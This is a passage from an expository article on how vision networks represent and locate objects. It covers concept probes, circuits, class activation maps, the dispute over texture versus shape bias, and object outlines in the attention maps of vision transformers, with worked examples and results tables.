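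Fong and Vedaldi trained these weights for the 682 concepts in Broden that have pixel masks, using activations from an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, and tested them on separate images. The combination matched or beat the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer, and this share fell steadily to 75.7% in the fifth. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image on average, which made the learned weights unreliable.

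Most of the benefit comes from a small number of units. When the fifth-layer units were ranked by the size of their weights, performance peaked with the top 8 for parts, the top 16 for objects and the top 128 for colours. Performance for parts declined as more units were added, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) used the 16-unit version as one of its baselines.

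Many units also respond to several concepts. Unit 66 in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so the label "sheep" is too narrow. A single unit often misses its concept altogether, which the pooled IoU score doesn't show. For many pictures of dogs, the best dog unit has an IoU of exactly 0, often because its activation never reaches the threshold.

Combining units improved performance five- to sixfold for self-supervised networks, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels. Older self-supervised networks were found to have few object detectors, but this is partly because they spread the same information over more units.

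The IoU covers only images that contain the concept, so a "wheel" combination isn't penalized for responding to plates in a kitchen. Fong and Vedaldi's separate classification test also includes images without the concept, and in that test the learned weights matched or beat the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts in the fifth layer. The learned weights are a probe, so the network itself may not combine the units this way.

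### From windows and wheels to a car

The network's weights show how later layers use units in earlier layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied these weights in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit.

Before negative values become zero, a unit's activation at position *p* is

z(p) = b + Σ꜀ Σᵤ w꜀(u) · a꜀(p + u)

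The sum runs over all units *c* in the layer below and all offsets *u* within the filter's window, and *b* is a constant. The weights *w꜀(u)* between a lower unit and a higher one form a small grid, often 5 by 5. When the lower unit responds above the centre, it raises the higher unit's activation if the weight at the top of the grid is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Olah and colleagues found a car detector in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer. It has positive weights from a window unit at the top of the weight grid and from a wheel unit at the bottom, so it responds most to windows above wheels, the usual arrangement in a car.

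Suppose, for illustration, that the window unit has a weight of 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, the wheel unit has the reverse, and *b* is −8. An upright car that activates both lower units with a strength of 3 gives 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. An upside-down car gives −3 − 3 − 8 = −14, which becomes zero. Windows without wheels give 6 − 8 = −2, which also becomes zero. But windows with an activation of 5 would give 10 − 8 = 2, so the car detector would respond even without wheels. A weighted sum favours the right arrangement, but strong evidence for one part can make up for the absence of another.

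In the next layer, the network mixes the car signal into units that respond mainly to dogs, so the circuit does not end in a dedicated car unit.

### Left- and right-facing dog heads

ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues traced one group of them through four layers. The first three layers have separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two sets mirror each other, and each has negative weights to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing units. Units in the fourth layer have positive weights from both sets and respond to a head facing either way.

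The position of the weights matters at two steps. Some units respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights from the head unit are positive only on the side where the head should be, so a head on the wrong side does not activate them in the same way. Where the two sets merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation. This brings the snouts of left- and right-facing dogs to the same point in the new activation map.

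Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training did not produce something simpler, such as a unit that adds up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. But they acknowledge that more direct connections also run from units for parts of the head to the later head units, bypassing the left- and right-facing ones, so the network may contain the simpler solution as well.

How strong is the evidence for such readings? Olah and colleagues give seven kinds, using units that detect curves as their example:

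- Images synthesized to activate the unit as strongly as possible show curves.
- Natural pictures that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial drawings of curves activate it only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
- When a picture is rotated, the unit's response fades and the unit for the next angle takes over.
- The incoming weights describe a way of detecting curves. They are positive along the curve wherever a simpler curve unit matches its direction, and negative for opposing directions.
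- Later units that use the curve units respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- A set of weights written by hand on the same principle behaves much like the original.

They did not do all of this for cars and dog heads. For a dog-head unit that responds to any pose, they rely on a synthesized image, natural pictures and the weights. The synthesized image shows an anatomy that no dog could have, so it is better evidence for which parts matter than for how they fit together. They also simplified many of the grids of weights by multiplying two successive steps of the network together and ignoring the step in between that sets negative values to zero.

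*Zoom In* left for later a test of whether editing the weights of the dog-head circuit changes the network's behaviour as predicted. Olah's slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, report that removing the right-facing head-and-neck unit made the network misclassify animals facing right. The slides give no error rates and no comparison with left-facing animals, so the size and specificity of the effect are unclear.

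### Does the arrangement of parts matter?

A network could have head units without representing heads as parts of bodies. It could detect a head, four legs and a torso, add up the evidence and classify the picture as a horse wherever those parts appeared. This strategy can be fairly accurate. In BagNets, each unit receives input from a square of the picture at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, yet the networks classify between 41% and 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

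A part and its object can have similar patterns of weights simply because they appear in the same pictures, so this similarity does not settle whether the network combines parts into objects. In Net2Vec's classification test, for example, the concepts with weights most like those for "dog" were muzzle, paw and tail. The head-and-neck units are stronger evidence because their weights depend on where the head is, but they do not show that the network can assign each head to the right body when a picture contains two animals.

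Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, directly tested how much the arrangement of parts matters. Cutting up and shuffling a photograph damages the parts and adds artificial edges, so they shuffled positions inside the network instead. They trained base networks whose units took input from squares 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, and froze the weights. They then trained a second network, which could combine information from the whole picture, to classify images from the base network's output. To change the arrangement of the parts while keeping the parts intact, they moved the base network's feature vectors to random positions, then measured how much accuracy fell.

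Shuffling did severe damage for 125 classes of hand-drawn sketches, especially when the base network saw only small squares, but little for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. ImageNet fell in between. Shuffling only between neighbouring positions did much less harm than shuffling across the whole picture, so the damage came mainly from the loss of the overall layout.

Shuffling also affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. With the 11-pixel base network, classes kept between 0.05 and 0.91 of their score after shuffling. Zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which have distinctive textures, were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. For the animal photographs, the range was only 0.61 to 0.96.

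In another version, the second network trained on features shuffled into a fixed order. Adding this network to the base network did not improve results on ImageNet or the animal photographs. It still helped somewhat on sketches, but less than when the features were in the correct order. Convolutional networks can therefore learn how features are arranged, and they rely on arrangement mainly where local texture is not enough.

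The arrangements they learn are limited in scale. Even for sketches, accuracy improved little when the base network could see squares more than 47 pixels wide, and a 47-pixel square covers only 4% to 5% of the picture. Farahat and colleagues also looked for the smallest crop that a network still classified correctly. The network with the largest receptive field often needed a smaller crop, such as a zebra's face, than the network with the smallest. Its wider view had apparently helped it learn distinctive features of intermediate size, but they found no evidence that it represented an object's global shape.

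*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested how well networks recognize global shape, using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network chooses among nine categories for each picture and scores a point only if it gets both right, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, got 16.67% of the pairs right. BagNets, which classify images from small local patches, got between 1.38% and 5.5%, so the edges where pieces meet are not enough to identify the pictures.

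ResNet-50 thus performs well above chance but is far from reliable, and its internal activations are consistent with this. Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made from the same pieces with pairs that showed the same kind of object made from different pieces. In every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, activations were more alike for two pictures that shared pieces than for two that shared a category. Training methods that make networks depend less on texture hardly raised the anagram score, even though they raised the usual measure of preference for shape over texture.

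These results are compatible with the car and dog-head circuits. A car unit can require windows above wheels within its receptive field while the network as a whole remains poor at recognizing an object from its overall layout. The anagrams also use square pieces that cut across heads and legs, and Doshi and colleagues note that the test does not directly measure how parts combine into an object. A network that is bad at recognizing painted animals would also score low.

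A convolutional design may not be the only obstacle, because a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels scored 23.61%, not far above ResNet-50. A transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text scored 77.78%, though its ImageNet accuracy was similar.

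## Why a class label is enough to locate an object, and where it fails

A classifier's training loss depends only on class probabilities, yet some of its units learn to respond where a lamp, a wheel or a dog's head is. This happens because of how the network computes the class score from its activation maps.

### What the gradient strengthens

Take a network whose last convolutional layer produces an activation map fₖ(p) for each unit *k*, where *p* is one of *N* positions. The network averages each map over all positions, a step called global average pooling. The score of class *c* is a weighted sum of these averages:

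S(c) = Σₖ w(k, c) · (1/N) Σₚ fₖ(p)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities P(c) by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If the correct class is *y*, the loss is −log P(y), and a small change in one activation changes the loss at the rate

∂L/∂fₖ(p) = (1/N) Σ꜀ [P(c) − 1(c = y)] · w(k, c)

The term 1(c = y) equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training pushes each activation in the direction that lowers the loss, so it tends to raise the activations of units with a positive weight for the correct class and lower those of units with a positive weight for wrong classes. The position *p* does not appear on the right-hand side, so each unit gets the same push at every position in the image.

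The location comes from the picture. A filter's weights change in proportion to the training signal from the label and to the input the filter received, summed over the positions where the unit was active. Suppose a unit with a positive weight for "dog" responds weakly to both dogs' faces and grass. A picture of a dog on a lawn strengthens both responses. A picture of a cow on a lawn weakens the response to grass, because the grass wrongly raised the score for "dog". Over many pictures, the changes for grass largely cancel, while the changes for faces add up. Because the filter is the same at every position, it ends up responding to a dog's face wherever the face is.

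*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as multiple-instance learning. Each picture is a bag of patches with a single label, which means only that at least one patch shows the object. The network has to learn which patches those are by comparing many bags.

AlexNet, the architecture with the lamp units, has no averaging step. Its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so the training signal varies across the image. But its convolutional filters use the same weights at every position, and objects appear in many places, so the argument holds approximately.

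The sum over classes also suggests why part units are an efficient use of a layer. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units for 1,000 classes, so it cannot give each class its own unit. A wheel unit can help identify cars, buses and bicycles, with a separate weight for each class, and pictures of all three train it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) searched for the small patches that gave the most evidence for each class and found such overlaps. Beaks were evidence for flamingos but also led to confusion with storks, and the edge between suit and neck that identified bridegrooms occurred in many other classes. These cases show that classes share cues, but not that part units form because of this sharing.

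### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the averaging step to turn a classifier into a localizer. The order of the two sums in the class score does not matter, so the score can also be written as

S(c) = (1/N) Σₚ M(c, p), where M(c, p) = Σₖ w(k, c) · fₖ(p)

The class activation map (CAM), M, gives each position's contribution to the score of class *c*, and the score is the average of M over all positions. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum, which only multiplies the score by *N*.) The map needs no extra training because the classifier has already learned the weights.

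In a 2 by 2 grid, for example, a dog's head might be at the top left and its legs along the bottom. Reading row by row, the head unit's map is (4, 0; 0, 0) and the leg unit's map is (0, 0; 1, 1). Their weights for "dog" are 2 and 0.5. The class activation map is therefore (8, 0; 0.5, 0.5), and its mean is 9/4 = 2.25. Averaging each unit's map first gives the same score, because the unit averages are 1 and 0.5, and 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25.

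To get a box from a map, Zhou and colleagues keep the positions above 20% of the maximum and draw a box around the largest connected region. In the example, that cutoff is 1.6, so only the head remains. A 5% cutoff, or 0.4, would also keep the legs, and the box would fill the whole grid even though the network and its score were the same.

The dog's head dominates the map because training favours the part that best distinguishes the class over the whole object. Many animals have legs, so legs do little to separate dogs from cats and get a small weight. The gradient also shrinks as P(y), the probability the network gives the correct class, approaches 1. Once detecting the head has brought P(y) close to 1, detecting the rest of the dog hardly lowers the loss. The maps that Zhou and colleagues show fit this explanation. They highlight the head of a briard (a dog breed) or a hen, and the plates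 of a barbell. For one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

Average pooling should help a network find somewhat more of an object, because each additional part it detects raises the average, while max pooling needs only one strong position. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in GoogLeNet and found localization errors of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling, at similar classification accuracy. *Is object localization for free?* (Oquab et al., 2015) had used max pooling, and its network predicted the approximate locations of objects but not their extents.

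Those errors are calculated under the ImageNet competition's rules, which allow five guesses per picture. A picture counts as correct if at least one guess has the right class and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The modified GoogLeNet failed to name the class in five guesses for 13.2% of pictures, so about 30 of its 43 points of error came from pictures where it named the class but its box didn't overlap the true one enough. A finer grid improved localization. The original GoogLeNet, with 7 by 7 maps, classified better than the modified version, with 14 by 14 maps, but its localization error was higher, at 49.3%.

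On the competition's test set, a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes reduced CAM's error to 37.1%. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on boxes. That comparison understates the gap between CAM and training on boxes, because AlexNet is the weaker architecture. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%.

### How much later methods improved on CAM

Finding objects with a network trained only on image labels became a research field called weakly supervised object localization. Most new methods were designed to spread the map over the whole object. Hide-and-Seek, for example, blanks out random squares in the training pictures so that the network cannot depend on one part of the object. Other methods erase the region with the strongest response during training. By 2019, the best published accuracy for naming and locating an object with one guess had risen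 from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs.

Choe and colleagues concluded that these gains were not real. Researchers had tuned the new methods using box labels, in some cases those of the test pictures. Many had also compared methods at one fixed threshold, although the best threshold differs between methods. For example, a method that flattens the map gets a larger box at a 20% threshold even if its map is no better.

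Choe and colleagues tuned CAM and five later methods on the same small set of pictures with boxes or masks, trying 30 random settings for each method. They supplied the correct class and scored every method at its own best threshold. The table gives averages over three architectures. The ImageNet and bird figures are the percentage of pictures with a box IoU of at least 0.5, and the OpenImages figures are average precision over pixels.

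| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob at the centre of every picture | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek, the best later method on average | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Direct training on the tuning set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The centre blob involves no learning, so class labels account for only 11 of CAM's 63.5 points on ImageNet. The tuning pictures number 10 per class for ImageNet and about 5 for birds. Training a simple model directly on them worked better than using them to tune any of the six methods. On birds, two thirds of the random settings did worse than the blob. Choe and colleagues suspect this is because every picture in the collection shows a bird, so only the parts that differ between species help predict the label.

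Some errors would remain even with a perfect classifier. Duck pictures contain water more often than visible feet. If water is stronger evidence for "duck" than a duck's feet are, any threshold on the map low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove this for maps that give the exact probability of the class at each position. They suggest adding pictures of ducks with visible feet and pictures of water without ducks to the data.

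The best thresholds in their table still depend on box labels. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that tuning on hand-drawn boxes overstates accuracy, and proposes generating the boxes automatically. Predictable object positions can also inflate scores. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) concludes that average localization scores on chest X-rays largely reflect where each finding usually occurs.

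### Localization in 2025 and 2026

In recent results, class labels supply an object's rough location fairly well, but not its extent. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) reports results on the bird photographs at three IoU thresholds. One test applied CAM to VGG16, a convolutional network, trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one picture into another. The resulting box had an IoU of at least 0.3 for 91.1% of pictures, but at least 0.7 for only 28.6%. TS-CAM, which uses a transformer's attention, reached 98.9% and 49.9%. Transformers therefore brought a real gain on this test, although the comparison changes the architecture as well as the method.

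Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pro2SAM* that transformer maps have a different weakness, covering most of the object but spilling into the background. Their method uses a transformer's map to choose among masks from Segment Anything. It names and locates the object with one guess in 66.85% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 43.6% for the original CAM. But Segment Anything learned from masks, so the result does not show that class labels are enough. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *TeD-Loc*, avoid masks and use CLIP's text vectors and rough labels derived from CAM-type maps. They report a gain of about 5% over earlier methods, but their training signals also go beyond class names.

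Attempts to fix CAM itself have had mixed results. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch to the classifier. It also tests the branch with Grad-CAM, a CAM variant that takes its weights from gradients and so needs no averaging step. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the branch raised the average score over the three IoU levels by 0.94 points but lowered accuracy at the usual 0.5 level by 1.67 points. *Region-CAM* (2025) does better than three other methods at every threshold tested, but its results still vary with the threshold.

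The most direct evidence that class labels don't specify an object's extent comes from an experiment that added box labels. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), training with boxes raised the localization score of Grad-CAM on birds from 0.584 to 0.715, while classification accuracy barely changed (74.9% without boxes, 74.8% with them). Two networks can therefore classify birds equally well even though their maps differ greatly, and training on class labels alone does not favor the better map. Training the map itself to match the boxes raised the score further, to 0.769, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

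### Small patches can be enough

A network can also classify an image correctly without representing the object's outline, or even without using the object. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets to test how well a network can classify images using only small patches. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, which limits each position in the last layer to a small square of the image. A linear classifier scores each square for every class, and the network averages the scores. This improves on ordinary class activation mapping because each value in the map depends only on a small, known part of the image.

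A network that classified ImageNet pictures from 17-pixel squares had the correct class among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. Because such a network adds up the evidence from each square and ignores how the squares are arranged, a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a whole bicycle.

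Some of the evidence was outside the object. The tench is a large fish that anglers hold up for the camera, and BagNets often recognized it by fingers against a greenish background. A map for "tench" can therefore show accurately what the classifier used, yet mark the fingers instead of the fish.

Ordinary networks share some of this behaviour. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures in a way that kept local texture but destroyed the overall layout, the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked several regions of a picture, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of the separate masks add up. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 when the regions were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed more interaction between regions. BagNets are therefore a better model of VGG-16 than of the stronger networks that followed it.

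### The dispute over texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

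The training pictures matter more here than the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this set chose the shape 81% of the time. BagNets with 9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, so small patches had lost most of their value for classification. Training ResNet-50 on both sets and then fine-tuning it on ordinary ImageNet also raised the average precision of an object detector built on it from 70.7 to 75.1 on PASCAL VOC.

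One problem with the cat-and-elephant test, however, is that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background, the shape scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised them on the original test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the repainting also carries over pieces of shape, and that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes.

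Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from the pictures at a time. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares, or smoothed away surface detail while keeping the edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, with results from 20 people for comparison.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
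| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

For a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares are about 75 pixels across in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The basic ResNet-50 still works after the coarse shuffle but not after the fine one, so it seems to depend on structures between those sizes, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Object parts are roughly that size. Farahat and colleagues similarly found little benefit from squares wider than 47 pixels.

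The case against texture bias is weaker than the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper suggests. By their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the fine detail, so the test may understate how much the networks rely on texture. The artificial edges that Farahat and colleagues avoided may also account for part of the damage from shuffling. Modern training often includes pictures with missing or pasted pieces, which may have prepared the newer networks for shuffled squares.

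Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point to a flaw in the scoring. With answers limited to a few categories, convolutional networks chose the shape for 20% of the mixed images and the texture for 30%, so the usual ratio, which counts only those answers, ignores the other half. Their own test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and measures how high the network ranks the correct class among all its labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on theirs, where 0.5 means no preference. But they chose ten classes that are easy to recognize by shape and ten that are easy to recognize by texture. The 0.49 therefore shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it appears alone, but not which one it relies on more when both are present.

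Newer models rely more on shape. On the test by Kim and colleagues, transformers trained on captioned images or with DINOv2, a successor to DINO, all relied mainly on shape. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP came closest to people, while a plain vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so the change does not come from attention alone. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested probes that use a transformer's activations to separate an object from its background. In several recent models, random textures did not reduce the probes' accuracy. The shape cues appeared in models trained with labels, with captions and without any annotation, even though the attention maps of label-trained transformers outline objects poorly.

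## Object outlines in the attention maps of vision transformers

Class activation mapping starts from a class score, but in a vision transformer, objects can also be located using the map of attention weights from the CLS token to the image patches. Caron and colleagues found that this map often outlines the main object in the last layer of DINO, but does so much less well in the same architecture trained on class labels. Later experiments support this difference for the last layer, but not for the network as a whole.

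### How DINO learns

DINO's student learns to match the teacher's output for another crop of the same picture. Each network turns a crop into 65,536 numbers, and a softmax turns these into probabilities, as if they were classes, though nobody has defined what the classes are. Two of the crops are large, typically covering more than half of the picture, and the others are small. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. For a large crop *g* and any other crop *v* of the same picture, the loss is

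L(g, v) = −Σₖ Pₜ(k | g) · log Pₛ(k | v)

Here Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Training thus pushes the student's output for a dog's ear towards the teacher's output for most of the dog.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, so that no single output dominates, and sharpens the probabilities, so that they do not all become equal. The slowly changing teacher also matters. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, the features classified ImageNet pictures with 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

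### From attention weights to a mask

Caron and colleagues make each mask from one attention head in the last layer. They scale the head's attention weights from the CLS token to the patches so that the weights add up to 1. The mask consists of the patches with the largest weights, added in descending order until their weights reach 60% of the total. The score is the mask's IoU with the human-drawn mask, which they call Jaccard similarity.

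Suppose a picture has nine patches with weights .30, .20, .15, .10, .07, .06, .05, .04 and .03. The first two add up to .50, and the third brings the sum to .65, so the mask has three patches. If the object covers those three and one more, the two masks share three patches and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.75.

Caron and colleagues applied this to the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, using the best head of each network. The networks are small transformers with six heads per layer and patches 16 or 8 pixels wide. The table gives the scores as percentages, along with those of three other self-supervised methods.

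| Training | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Class labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 | – |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 | – |
| SwAV | 46.8 | – |
| BYOL | 47.8 | – |

An untrained network probably spreads its attention almost evenly, so the mask would cover about 60% of the picture. A random mask of that size has an IoU of 0.21 with an object that fills a quarter of the picture, so a score of 22 is close to chance. Training on labels raises the score by 2 to 5 points, while DINO raises it by 23 or 24.

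Removing the small crops from DINO's training lowers its score by less than one point, even though matching an ear to a dog might teach the student to use information from the whole dog. MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL also compare different views of a picture, using different rules, and they score slightly higher than DINO. The outlines therefore don't depend on DINO's specific training method.

The scores have some weaknesses. Choosing the best head requires human masks, so someone without them might not get the same result. Photographers also tend to put the main object in the middle, so a map that just highlights the centre could score well, and the table has no baseline to check for this, like the centre blob of Choe and colleagues. But centring can't explain everything, because individual heads in DINO also pick out things like a small flag or partly hidden bushes.

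The main text of the DINO paper gives the threshold as 60%, but an appendix gives the same scores for masks that keep 80%, so one of the two figures is presumably a mistake. The difference could affect the scores. With 80%, the mask in the example would have five patches, and its IoU would be 0.8 if they included the object's fourth patch and 0.5 if they didn't.

### Good outlines in the middle layers

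In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) applied the 60% rule to every layer of six transformers, not only the last, again using the best head. Each transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads per layer. One was trained on class labels, and another was CLIP. DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained by comparing views of pictures, and MAE and BEiT by filling in hidden patches. MAE hides 75% of the patches and reconstructs their pixels, while BEiT hides about 40% and predicts a code for each. The human masks came from PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet pictures with outlined parts.

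In all six networks, the IoU levels off around layers 3 to 6. Up to that point, the maps from the label-trained network and CLIP score about as well as the others. Their scores then fall clearly around the middle of the network, while those of MoCo, MAE and BEiT stay close to DINO's. A label-trained transformer therefore separates the object from the background, but its late attention maps no longer show this separation.

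They instead show a pattern that Walmer and colleagues call sparse and repeating. CLS and the patch tokens all attend strongly to a few patches in seemingly arbitrary places. The same patches recur across heads and layers but differ from picture to picture. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the network has finished analysing the scene by then and is using the remaining layers to reach its answer. In support of this, they compared the output of each attention step with the information that bypasses it. The two become very different in the label-trained network and CLIP at about the depth where the patterns appear, but remain similar in DINO and MoCo.

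The late layers still contain information about the object, however. Walmer and colleagues averaged the patch features within each object's human-annotated mask, then clustered the averages. The clusters matched object categories much better for the label-trained network and CLIP than for DINO.

MAE is the most informative of the self-supervised cases because its CLS attention still tends to align with the object, even though its training does not compare crops and no part of its loss applies to the CLS token. An outline can therefore form without either kind of training signal.

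BEiT's best heads come close to DINO, but in sample maps from the first head of its last layer, the attention does not match the object well. Scoring only the best head can hide such differences. Walmer and colleagues point out that BEiT has no separate decoder, so its last layers must also do the reconstruction.

Patch size also matters. A version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches keeps a much better IoU in its late layers, and label-trained networks with 32-pixel patches still give some attention to objects. Walmer and colleagues think the repeating patterns may be a sign of overfitting, which these networks would show less because they have 49 patches instead of 196. CLIP's IoU also rose sharply in the last layer when they averaged the maps of all the patch tokens instead of using the CLS token's map.

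All the transformers studied also have heads in which each patch attends to its neighbour on a particular side, such as the patch directly above. In most of the networks, these heads are in the early layers. Unlike a convolutional filter, attention has no built-in way to detect whether one feature lies above another, and these heads may provide one.

### Outlines from labels alone

Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, kept the class labels and changed the architecture. They tested CRATE, a transformer-like network in which each layer approximates one step towards maximizing an explicit quantity:

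R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z stands for all the token vectors. R is roughly the number of bits needed to encode them to a fixed precision, and is large when the vectors are spread out. Rᶜ is the number of bits needed after projecting them onto a set of learned low-dimensional subspaces, U, and is small when the tokens lie close together in those subspaces. The last term counts the non-zero entries in Z. Each layer first applies an attention step that lowers Rᶜ, which draws similar tokens together, and then a step that makes the vectors sparse.

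The attention step closely resembles the standard one. An ordinary head has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, while a CRATE head uses one matrix for all three. The weight from CLS to patch *j* is then

A(j) = exp(Uz_CLS · Uzⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Uz_CLS · Uzₘ)

A patch gets a high attention weight roughly when its key vector points in the same direction as the CLS token's query vector. Because a standard head computes queries and keys with separate matrices, CLS can attend to patches whose embeddings are very different from its own.

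Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and standard transformers on the same 14 million labelled pictures from the full ImageNet, which has 21,841 classes. They then made masks from the attention maps for the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation pictures. For each object class, they took the head whose mask fitted best and averaged the IoU over classes and pictures. The table gives this mean IoU as a percentage for networks with 8-pixel patches, including two hybrids that each have only one of CRATE's two steps.

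| Network | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Standard attention, CRATE's second step | Labels | 18.4 | – |
| CRATE's attention, standard second step | Labels | 22.0 | – |
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Standard transformer | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

Most of CRATE's gain in the small network comes from the attention step, which alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.8 points. But both steps were needed in a harder test using MaskCut, which groups patches by the similarity of their features and tries to separate several objects in a picture. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the full CRATE had an average precision of 0.8 out of 100, against 0.2 and 0.0 for the hybrids. All these scores are very low, and even the small DINO network reached only 2.4.

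The mean IoU scores are not comparable with the 45.9 in the earlier table. As Yu and colleagues describe it in their appendix, their rule keeps the 60% of patches with the highest weights, instead of the patches that hold 60% of the weight, so every mask covers 60% of the picture. If an object class fills 15% of a picture, a random mask scores about 14% and the best possible mask scores 25%. Good and bad maps therefore get similar scores, and the 14.1 for the small standard transformer may be no better than chance.

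CRATE's advantage also shrinks from 9.8 points in the small network to 4.4 in the base one, because the standard transformer improves with size and CRATE does not. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gap keeps shrinking in larger networks. After further training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, the base CRATE reached 79.5% accuracy and the standard transformer 85.8%, though CRATE has 39 million weights and the standard transformer has 103 million.

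Some CRATE heads seem to specialize in parts. In a picture of a horse, Yu and colleagues found heads that marked the legs, the body, the face and the ears, and the same heads marked similar regions on other animals. They picked these heads by eye, so this is only an illustration.

### Objective, architecture or place of measurement

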